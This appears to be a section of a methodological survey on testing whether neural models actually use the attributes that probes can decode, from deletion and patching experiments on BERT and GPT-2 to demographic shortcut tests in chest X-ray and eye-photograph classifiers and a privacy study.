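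The errors a model makes after a deletion can also help show whether it uses the attribute. In a version of the experiment with the word hidden, deleting the broad part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Many of the new errors put a noun or verb where a function word belonged. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the deletion, and for 3,982 of them afterwards. General damage to the activations would be less likely to produce this pattern.

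Deleting an attribute at one layer tests only whether later computation uses it. After BERT's last layer, only the step that outputs a word remains, so a deletion there would miss any earlier use of the phrase boundaries. With the word hidden, deleting the boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier deletion removed. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues deleted the part of speech at each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

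### Deleting less

INLP had to remove most of BERT's last layer to hide grammatical relations, which makes it a poor tool for this job. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with methods that delete only one direction for each possible label. That meant 41 directions for grammatical relations instead of 779 projections in their own run of INLP. Each cell gives the accuracy of word prediction after deleting the property and, behind the slash, after deleting as many random directions:

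| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Detailed part of speech (%) | Broad part of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so by the method's rule there was no evidence of use. Mean projection and LEACE gave clear results for all three. Supplying the true labels restored accuracy to about 97% with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations with INLP. Full recovery would be slightly above the original 94%, because in the earlier study the labels and retraining raised the accuracy of an unaltered BERT by 3 to 4 points.

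The size of the effect depends heavily on the deletion method. Deleting grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. A new probe for the property had 14.3% accuracy after either mean projection or LEACE, so the additional loss with mean projection probably comes from removing other information. An auditor measuring how much a model relies on an attribute should therefore prefer the method that removes the attribute while changing the representation least.

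Deleting random directions is a lenient control when so few directions are deleted. The directions that separate parts of speech are probably among those along which BERT's activations vary most, whereas 41 random directions out of 768 carry little information of any kind. A stricter control would delete directions that are unrelated to the property but along which the activations vary just as much. The test with the true labels partly makes up for the lenient control, because part-of-speech labels could not restore unrelated information.

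### Changing the attribute's value

A counterfactual intervention changes an attribute's value instead of deleting the attribute. For example, a researcher can change the activations for a singular noun into those for a plural noun. If the model uses the attribute, its output should change to match the new value, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in performance.

One way to test this is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris"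 instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

Patching a whole component copies everything that differs between the two inputs. To test whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex, the two résumés should therefore differ in nothing else. A narrower edit copies only the position along one direction v of length 1:

h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here h_A and h_B are the activations for inputs A and B. The edit moves h_B to h_A's position along v and leaves the components of h_B orthogonal to v unchanged.

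Researchers can also change an attribute's value without a matching pair of inputs, by moving the activations until a probe predicts the desired value. AlterRep does this with the linear classifiers that INLP trains. It moves the component that the classifiers use to the other side of their boundaries, whereas INLP deletes that component. Other methods use the gradient of a nonlinear probe to change each activation, within a set limit, in the direction that makes the new value more probable.

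### Checking the edit itself

An edit should change the attribute fully and leave everything else as it was. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two qualities completeness and selectivity, and measure them with separate probes that play no part in making the edit. For an attribute with two values, let q be the probability that such a probe gives to the new value after the edit. Then

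completeness of a change = q

completeness of a deletion = 1 − 2|q − ½|

If an intervention changes an attribute's value and a probe then assigns 90% probability to the new value, the intervention's completeness is 0.9. A perfect deletion would leave the probe assigning equal probability to both values, so if it still assigns 90% to one of them, completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in a probe's probabilities for another attribute, divided by the largest change possible. If that probe's probability for its answer falls from 90% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. The overall score, called reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

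They tried this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the number of the subject, "boy". The attribute that should stay the same was the number of the nearest noun, "keys". These are the scores at the last layer for four of the six methods, at the settings that gave each its best reliability:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
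|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep led only in the last three. No method did well at every layer.

The deletions had low completeness because the probes did not become undecided between singular and plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is the probes' training on ordinary sentences, in which every noun is singular or plural, so the training data included no activations without a number. A new probe trained on the altered activations might have found little information about number. But the model's later layers were also trained on ordinary activations, so they too may treat a "deleted"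 number as singular or plural. This counts against using deletion to study what an existing model does.

Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. Most settings of AlterRep lowered this to almost zero. A model that had only lost the subject's grammatical number would still be right about half the time by chance, so BERT was choosing the verb that matched the false number.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property: its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. A probe tests for information and a deletion can test for use, but only changing the encoded value shows whether the model acts on a false value as if it were true.

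Even a perfect selectivity score covers only the attributes on the researcher's list, which had only one entry in this experiment. If editing a patient's encoded race also shifts an unlisted correlate, such as disease severity, the diagnosis may change because of that correlate.

### Copies that the edit misses

Suppose a hiring model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, that both equal +1 for women and −1 for men. The model's score for an applicant with average qualifications is 6 − h₁. A sparse probe that may use only one activation can pick either, since both identify everyone's sex perfectly. If it picks h₂, a researcher who sets that activation to zero will see no change:

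| Edit | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Set h₁ to 0 | 6 | 6 |

The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use sex. A new probe trained after the edit would expose the mistake, because it would find h₁ at once.

Now suppose another model gives everyone a score of 7 but subtracts 2 if either activation is positive. The woman again scores 5 and the man 7. Setting only h₁ or only h₂ to zero leaves her score at 5, because the other activation still triggers the penalty. Her score rises to 7 only when both are set to zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and each would have broken it, the window would have broken without either one, but it doesn't follow that neither stone had an effect. Testing one copy of the attribute at a time would therefore miss discrimination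 in a model that uses all the copies this way.

Real models can behave like this even without exact copies. Makelov and colleagues mention research in which researchers disabled one component of a language model and later components, normally inactive, took over.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They estimated how much the activations reveal about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The first half of the activations contained 2.2 nats of information, the second half 2.6, and the two together 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been about 4.8.

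Their remedy is the dropout probe, which hides a random share of the activations from the probe in each round of training. In the hiring example, with 40% of activations hidden, a probe that relied only on h₂ would have its input hidden 40% of the time, while a probe that used both copies would lose both only 16% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probe to use every copy, and an edit that follows the probe's slope then changes them all. Ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would also share its weight between two identical copies, but it gives more weight to the less noisy one if they differ in noise.

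The researchers tested this by giving the model ambiguous sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asking who had the telescope. They edited the activations towards one reading or the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. An earlier study with ordinary probes had found no such effect in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. With dropout probes, the answers shifted in the expected directions, strongly for one type of ambiguity and weakly for two others. The dropout probes were less accurate than ordinary ones, so better decoding does not explain the result. Editing towards the correct reading also improved the model's answers to a new set of difficult questions.

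Tucker and colleagues edited towards two opposite readings and saw opposite shifts, so general damage to the activations is unlikely to explain the results. However, edits made with a dropout probe change more of the activations than edits made with an ordinary one, and on the new set of questions the improvement was smaller for the strongest edits with the highest dropout. The researchers suspect that these edits produced activations unlike any the model normally computes.

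Two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, showed no effect with any probe; their probabilities never changed by more than 1 percentage point. This null result is more informative than one from ordinary probes would be, because the same method had found an effect in other versions of BERT. But these two models gave the same answer to every test sentence, edited or not, so the test could have missed a weak influence of grammar.

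### Edits that open an unused route

An edit can also change the output although the model never uses the edited direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero. So only h₃ carries the input to the output.

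The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines h₁ and h₂ equally. We can patch along v from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activations, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The difference along v comes from h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch also changes h₂, which does. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

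They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John go shopping together, and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and to do so it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to look for the direction along which patching has the desired effect. They searched inside a component of the ninth layer that earlier work had found to play almost no part in this task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its results.

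Each score is the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch copied | Inside the component (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the best direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5 | 127.5 |
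| All activations there | −8.0 | 123.6 |

When the researchers removed the part of the direction inside the component that cannot influence the output, most of the effect vanished. In the residual stream, they counted a part as ignored if the three attention heads known to matter most for the task do not read it. Copying all of the component's activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. After replacing the component's weights with random numbers, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the component learned.

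Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that directions everyone accepts also fail the test. In the tiny network, h₃ clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along the remainder alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test.

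This result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder's length is only 0.45. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, patching along it gives an output of 5, and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction v also passes, because its remainder points the same way. The tiny network has a single output, which can respond to only one direction. The example shows how a misleading edit works, but it can't show whether the test is sound for larger models.

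Their other objections are stronger. The patch inside the component changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The score in the table can be large even when the probabilities hardly change. For example, if the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an edit lowers it to 0.5025, the score is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a task, so one that shifts the preference by half would matter even if it seldom changes the answer on its own. They also found misleading directions in a test of factual recall, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

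Both groups agree on the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and almost nothing inside the component. The groups disagree about the word "illusion", since Wu and colleagues see such directions as ordinary facts about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the component might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think it more likely that the component plays no meaningful part in the task. This disagreement is less important for an audit, because if a hiring model's components cancel each other's information about sex, its decisions do not depend on that information in ordinary use. An auditor should therefore also copy whole components, which uses only activations that the component actually produced, and test any direction on inputs that were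 not used to find it.

### Readable early in training

Probes and edits can also give different results throughout a model's training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. Xun tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, on four kinds of task at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe to read the task's target, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. As a control, Xun used random directions of the same length.

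The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards at every model size. The models' own answers took far longer to become accurate, and in the largest model their AUROC rose from 0.52 at the start to 0.91 at the end. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, the effect of the edits was within the range expected from random directions. The edits made the answers worse in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That improvement had disappeared by step 16,000.

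According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but the experiment never showed a lasting causal stage. If no edit had any real effect and the 48 results were independent, five or more would still fall outside the range about 7% of the time. Xun specified tests in advance to determine when control over the output appears, but they were inconclusive. A replication with two models from another family counted as weak support under the study's own rules.

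The results also don't show that the models ignored the information. By the end of training, the largest model's answers were mostly right, so something in its activations must have carried the answer to the output. The edit followed the direction that was best for the probe, but a model can use the same information along another direction, as in the hiring example with two copies. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was also greater than the largest effect in the study. Xun's results are a good reason not to assume that a probe's direction will steer a model. Testing whether the models used the information would require deleting or changing it along every direction that encodes it.

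### What each pattern of results supports

The table applies to one layer and to inputs like those in the test. The probe beats chance on new data in every row but the last.

| Result of the intervention | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No intervention | The attribute is decodable. Nothing follows about use. |
| Deletion does no more harm than deleting equally many random directions | There is no evidence of use. The model may read another copy, or the deletion may be too crude to tell. |
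| Deletion does more harm than the random control, but supplying the true values does not repair it | The model needed something that the edit removed, which may not be the attribute. |
| Deletion does more harm than the random control, and supplying the true values repairs it | The model probably uses the attribute or a close correlate. |
| Changing the value moves the output to suit the new value, the opposite change moves it the other way, and probes for other attributes hardly react | This is good evidence of use, unless an unlisted correlate changed too. |
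| An edit along one direction changes the output, but copying the whole component does not | The edit may have opened a route that the model does not normally use. |
| Editing all the copies that fresh probes can find has no effect, and the same method does detect an attribute that the model is known to use | The model probably makes little use of the attribute from this layer on. |
| The probe is at chance, but patching between inputs that differ only in the attribute changes the output | The model uses the attribute in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. |

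## Do medical image models use the patient characteristics they encode?

A successful probe shows that a disease detector encodes a patient's age, sex or race, but not that it uses them. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, points out that a difference in accuracy between groups does not show use either. Researchers have therefore designed more direct tests, mostly on chest X-rays. The evidence that detectors use age is fairly strong, while the evidence for race varies with the disease and with how researchers define use.

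### Replacing the final layer

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise race, and also found that they could predict race from the activations of a network trained on disease. They concluded that such networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined whether this conclusion follows from the finding.

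The experiment, called a transfer test, freezes a network trained to predict disease and replaces its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. This amounts to a linear probe on the second-to-last layer. A clear failure to predict race would be informative because the disease score is also a weighted sum of that layer's activations. If no weighted sum separates the racial groups, the disease score cannot separate them either.

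A success is harder to interpret, because a new final layer may predict a characteristic that the original network does not use. Suppose a network sorts pictures by colour and computes two independent, normally distributed activations, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance. A picture is red if x₁ + x₂ is positive, and the object in it is round if x₁ − x₂ is positive. A new final layer can predict the shape perfectly from these activations, although shape is independent of colour and the network does not use it to determine colour.

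Glocker and colleagues ran the transfer test on four versions of the same kind of network, using X-rays from the CheXpert collection at Stanford. These are the AUROCs for telling each racial group from the others:

| What the frozen layers learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
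| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had not been trained on X-rays, yet race was as easy to read from it as from the disease networks, so training on disease had not made race easier to read. The diagnoses could still depend on race, because a disease layer could use racial information that general image features happen to carry.

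In one of three further checks, the researchers trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that the extra labels should improve disease detection if the tasks were closely related, but they did not. The joint network's AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than in the transfer test, so the disease network had retained much less information about race than it could have.

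Next, they looked at the directions along which the activations varied most. In the joint network, disease lay mainly along the second direction and race along the third and fourth, so the two were largely separate. But the disease-only network's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients.

The last check compared the network's errors across racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the network wrongly classified 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as free of findings, compared with 19% for White patients. The researchers then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The figures became 21% and 20%, so most of the difference came from who was in the test set. A gap for pleural effusion remained. On the resampled CheXpert data,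 the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race. Sutariya and Petersen read those results as showing racial shortcuts "only to a minor degree, if at all". That reading is reasonable for these networks, but none of the checks altered the encoding of race to see whether the diagnoses changed.

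### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did vary the encoding. Their networks had shared layers followed by two final layers, one for a disease and one for age. In each training step, the shared layers changed according to

update = disease correction + λ × age correction

A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly. A negative λ reverses the correction and weakens the encoding, as in adversarial training. The researchers trained 125 networks per experiment, using five random seeds for each of 25 values of λ. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on it to predict age. For pleural effusion, the probe's average error with λ at zero was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained directly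 on age.

They measured unfairness by how much the errors varied with age. They fitted two logistic regressions on age, one predicting whether the network would detect the disease in a sick patient and the other whether it would wrongly flag a healthy one. The unfairness score is the average size of the two slopes. A score of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of life.

If a network's unfairness comes from using age, weakening the encoding should make it fairer. The researchers tested this on the original data and on two altered versions, one with a larger age difference between sick and healthy patients and one with almost none:

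| Training data | Age difference (years) | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A negative correlation means that networks were fairer when age was harder to read from them. The correlation was strongest where age best predicted the disease and absent where age did not predict it, as expected if the networks used age as a shortcut.

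Measuring only how strongly the networks encoded age would not have revealed this. Among networks whose age probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had errors that varied by 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also tested race in networks that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They measured the encoding by the AUROC for race, so a shortcut should produce a positive correlation between encoding and unfairness. They found a correlation of 0.47. Some networks with weaker racial encoding were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

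In a study of a skin-disease network, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network's errors varied greatly with age. Weakening the encoding of age did not reliably help (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), so the researchers concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But the correlation was only slightly stronger (−0.22) on the original effusion data, which they counted as a case of shortcut learning, and the difference between the two correlations is well within chance.

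Shortcut testing trains a new network for each value of λ, so it evaluates a way of training networks and doesn't directly test the finished network that a hospital plans to install. Reversing the age correction may also remove signs of disease that resemble signs of age, and overall accuracy for effusion did fall when the encoding became weak.

### Encoding and fairness at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared networks on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient characteristics, six training methods and many settings. For each, they measured how well a linear probe could read the characteristic and how much the rate of missed disease differed between two groups. The correlations between these quantities, across networks trained with different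 settings, were high:

| Diagnostic task | Characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a network can encode a characteristic without using it. Their correlations are weaker evidence than Brown and colleagues' experiment, because Yang's group did not vary the encoding alone. For instance, a setting that makes a network fit its training data more closely could increase both the encoding and the gap.

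Training methods designed to remove shortcuts provide better evidence on whether models use the characteristics they encode. With ordinary training, the rate at which models missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that either prioritised the worst-served group or removed age from the activations could close this gap while keeping overall AUROC similar.

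The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays and correlated each network's fairness gap there with its gap on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, so the networks that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR were also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Of the 16 combinations of task and characteristic, 5 had a negative correlation and 3 more had a positive correlation below 0.5.

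On average, the networks that encoded least about the characteristic were the fairest elsewhere, ahead of those with the smallest gap in Boston. The paper gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this difference, which greatly overstates the evidence. The averages cover only 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic, and a rank test comparing 42 values with 42 others cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The researchers apparently treated 1,000 bootstrap samples as new data.

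Weaker encoding of race does not always bring a smaller performance gap between racial groups. When Sutariya and Petersen blacked out the area around the lungs, race became harder to detect in the model's representations at a second hospital, but the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the images weakened the encoding less but reduced the difference to 0.07.

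### What a model loses without the attribute

Another approach is to erase a characteristic from the activations, retrain the disease classifier and measure how much worse it becomes. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six networks. The characteristics included sex and race as well as other illnesses from the patients' records.

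| Characteristic | AUROC for reading it | Average loss in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, but erasing it had almost no effect on performance. The drop in performance after erasing a characteristic depended much less on how easily it could be read than on how strongly it was associated with the finding in the hospital's records. The strength of that association explained about half of the variation in the drop across all 1,440 combinations.

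After linear erasure, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. But erasing five of the characteristics with a nonlinear method gave the same ranking of their effects as linear erasure.

A drop in performance after erasure does not by itself show that the classifier was using a shortcut. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up around the lungs, so erasing its signs also erases signs of the findings the classifier is supposed to detect. Erasing signs of age raises the same problem.

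### Matching sick and healthy patients

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, tries to distinguish two reasons why erasing age information from a glaucoma classifier makes it worse. Glaucoma, an eye disease, is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The classifier could give older-looking eyes higher scores because older patients in its training data more often have glaucoma, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Glaucoma could also alter the activations in the same direction as ageing, even among patients of the same age, which Sharma calls an overlap.

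Testing the model on data where age does not predict the disease should distinguish a shortcut from an overlap. Erasing age should not harm performance on these data if the model was using age as a shortcut, but it should still do so if the features that encode age overlap with those that encode the disease.

The test uses frozen foundation models, with a logistic regression to detect the disease, and has four steps:

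1. Calculate the direction from men's average activations to women's, and from the average for patients under 60 to that for patients of 60 or over. Delete both directions, retrain the disease classifier and calculate the erasure cost, Δ = AUROC after erasure − AUROC before. A negative Δ means that erasure did harm.
2. Pair each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Retrain the classifier on these pairs alone, with and without erasure, to get the matched cost, Δ_M.
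3. Give each patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, calculate new directions from these false labels and delete them. This shuffled-attribute baseline measures the harm from deleting two directions that have nothing to do with age or sex.
4. Subtract the average baseline cost from the matched cost:

E = Δ_M − (1/K) Σₖ Δ_M,ₖ

Here Δ_M,ₖ is the matched cost with the k-th shuffle, and K is 20. A single set of pairs could be unusual, so Sharma repeats the matching 20 times and averages the results. A clearly negative excess cost, E, suggests overlap.

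For example, in the large version of the general image network DINOv2, erasure lowered the AUROC for cardiomegaly by 0.0096 after matching on age alone. Erasure with shuffled labels lowered it by 0.0016, so the excess drop was 0.0080. This baseline matters even more in earlier layers. In one of them, erasure after matching lowered the AUROC by 0.023, but this is not evidence of a large overlap because erasure with shuffled labels lowered it by 0.024.

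Sharma applied the test to two collections of eye photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and one of chest X-rays, with three networks for each disease. The table gives the range over the three networks:

| Disease and data | Erasure cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | −0.090 to −0.032 | +0.003 to +0.017 | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | −0.022 to −0.008 | −0.008 to +0.001 | −0.0009 to +0.0005 |
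| Cardiomegaly | −0.026 to −0.016 | −0.0080 to −0.0017 | −0.0002 to +0.0005 |
| Pleural effusion | −0.022 to −0.013 | −0.0004 to +0.0003 | −0.0004 to +0.0004 |

Erasure did harm in all 12 cases. After matching on age alone, some excess harm remained for cardiomegaly and for glaucoma in ODIR-5K. It disappeared when the pairs also had the same sex, so the classifiers had probably used sex as a clue. An auditor who matched only on age might have attributed this excess to an overlap with ageing. After full matching, every excess was within 0.001 of zero, well below 0.005, the smallest effect Sharma thinks the test can resolve. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the harm in every case.

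In PAPILA, Sharma could match only 79 of the 87 eyes with glaucoma to healthy eyes of similar age. Also matching on sex would have left too few pairs to train and test a classifier reliably. The pairs were therefore matched on age only, and the result is imprecise. In a check on an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% interval for the performance loss with matching ran from −0.033 to +0.029. This excludes an overlap as large as the full performance loss at that layer (0.099), but not a smaller one.

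### Checks with planted answers

To find out whether the test gives the right verdict, Sharma built cases with known answers:

- Added age difference: Sharma kept all the glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and selected younger healthy patients, which increased the average age difference from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, a network trained on eye photographs, the erasure cost rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess after age matching hardly changed, from −0.006 to −0.005, as it should if only the shortcut had grown.
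- Artificial diseases: Sharma also created disease labels that depended on a random direction in the activations, with or without the patient's true age. The test never reported an overlap when age played no part. When age acted purely as a shortcut, it wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2 and in none with RETFound. The false excesses reached about 0.005, which is where the stated resolution comes from.
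- Planted overlap: Sharma shifted the activations of sick patients along the age direction, so that disease made them look older to the classifier. The size of the shift was a quarter or half of a standard deviation.

The planted overlaps show that the test is much less sensitive for glaucoma than for cardiomegaly:

| Case | Shift | Erasure cost, all patients | Excess after full matching |
|---|---|---|---|
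| Glaucoma, RETFound | none | −0.022 | +0.001 |
| | 0.25 | −0.081 | −0.004 |
| | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.007 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2 | none | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| | 0.25 | −0.048 | −0.010 |
| | 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.024 |

For cardiomegaly, a planted overlap that added 0.025 to the performance drop from erasure produced an excess of −0.010. The real drop was 0.023, but the real excess was only −0.0002, so an overlap can hardly explain most of the drop. For glaucoma in ODIR-5K, a planted overlap that added 0.059 to the drop produced an excess of only −0.004, which is too small for the test to resolve. The real drop was 0.022, so the test could have missed an overlap large enough to explain all of it, and Sharma's conclusion is too strong for this disease. Sharma attributes the test's low sensitivity to the classifier, which can rebuild much of the erased signal from other directions.

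The disease scores support the shortcut explanation for PAPILA. Among healthy eyes, the glaucoma score rose with age, with a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 in ODIR-5K. PAPILA's healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so age predicts glaucoma unusually well in that dataset. After Sharma trained part of RETFound further on PAPILA, the correlation rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The AUROC for glaucoma barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the growing dependence on age.

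Even when a disease is strongly related to age, erasure may not reduce a classifier's performance on age-matched pairs. In ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predicted cataract with an AUROC of 0.73, but the classifiers reached about 0.96 on age-matched pairs, and erasure did essentially no harm there.

### Fairness and privacy

Membership inference, which means finding out whether a patient's records were in the training data, might be easier when a network strongly encodes that patient's characteristics. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether the two risks occur together.

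They trained 200 classifiers on the activations of a frozen X-ray network, each on a random half of the patients. Every patient was therefore in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. For each X-ray, they compared how strongly the two sets of classifiers favoured the correct labels:

θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the classifiers' scores for that X-ray, "in" refers to those that trained on it, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If training on an X-ray makes no difference to its average score, θ is 0.5, and an attacker can only guess. The researchers used the highest θ among a patient's X-rays as that patient's risk. They measured encoding by the probability that a linear probe gave to the patient's true group, adjusted for the groups' sizes.

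They wanted to show that encoding and risk are unrelated, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. A correlation may fail to reach significance just because the sample is small. If its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25, for example, the true correlation could be zero or fairly large. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the correlation is large enough to matter. The researcher decides in advance which correlations are too small to matter and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

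Askari and Golnari set the range for correlations at −0.1 to 0.1, after accounting for features such as how unusual a patient's X-rays were. They also required that encoding explain less than 1% of the additional variation in risk. All 72 associations in CheXpert met both conditions. In a second collection, 22 of 28 met the first and 27 of 28 met the second. The six that failed the first all concerned age, and in each of them stronger encoding was associated with slightly lower risk.

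The result for sex is less informative than the results for age and race. A linear probe could predict sex almost perfectly from one of the three networks, RAD-DINO, so the strength of the encoding cannot have varied much between patients.

Privacy depended much more on the classifier. With RAD-DINO on CheXpert, the AUROC for identifying training members was 0.69 for a linear classifier and 0.91 for a small neural network trained for 30 rounds. Stopping the neural network's training after five rounds lowered its AUROC to 0.69, with similar accuracy on disease.

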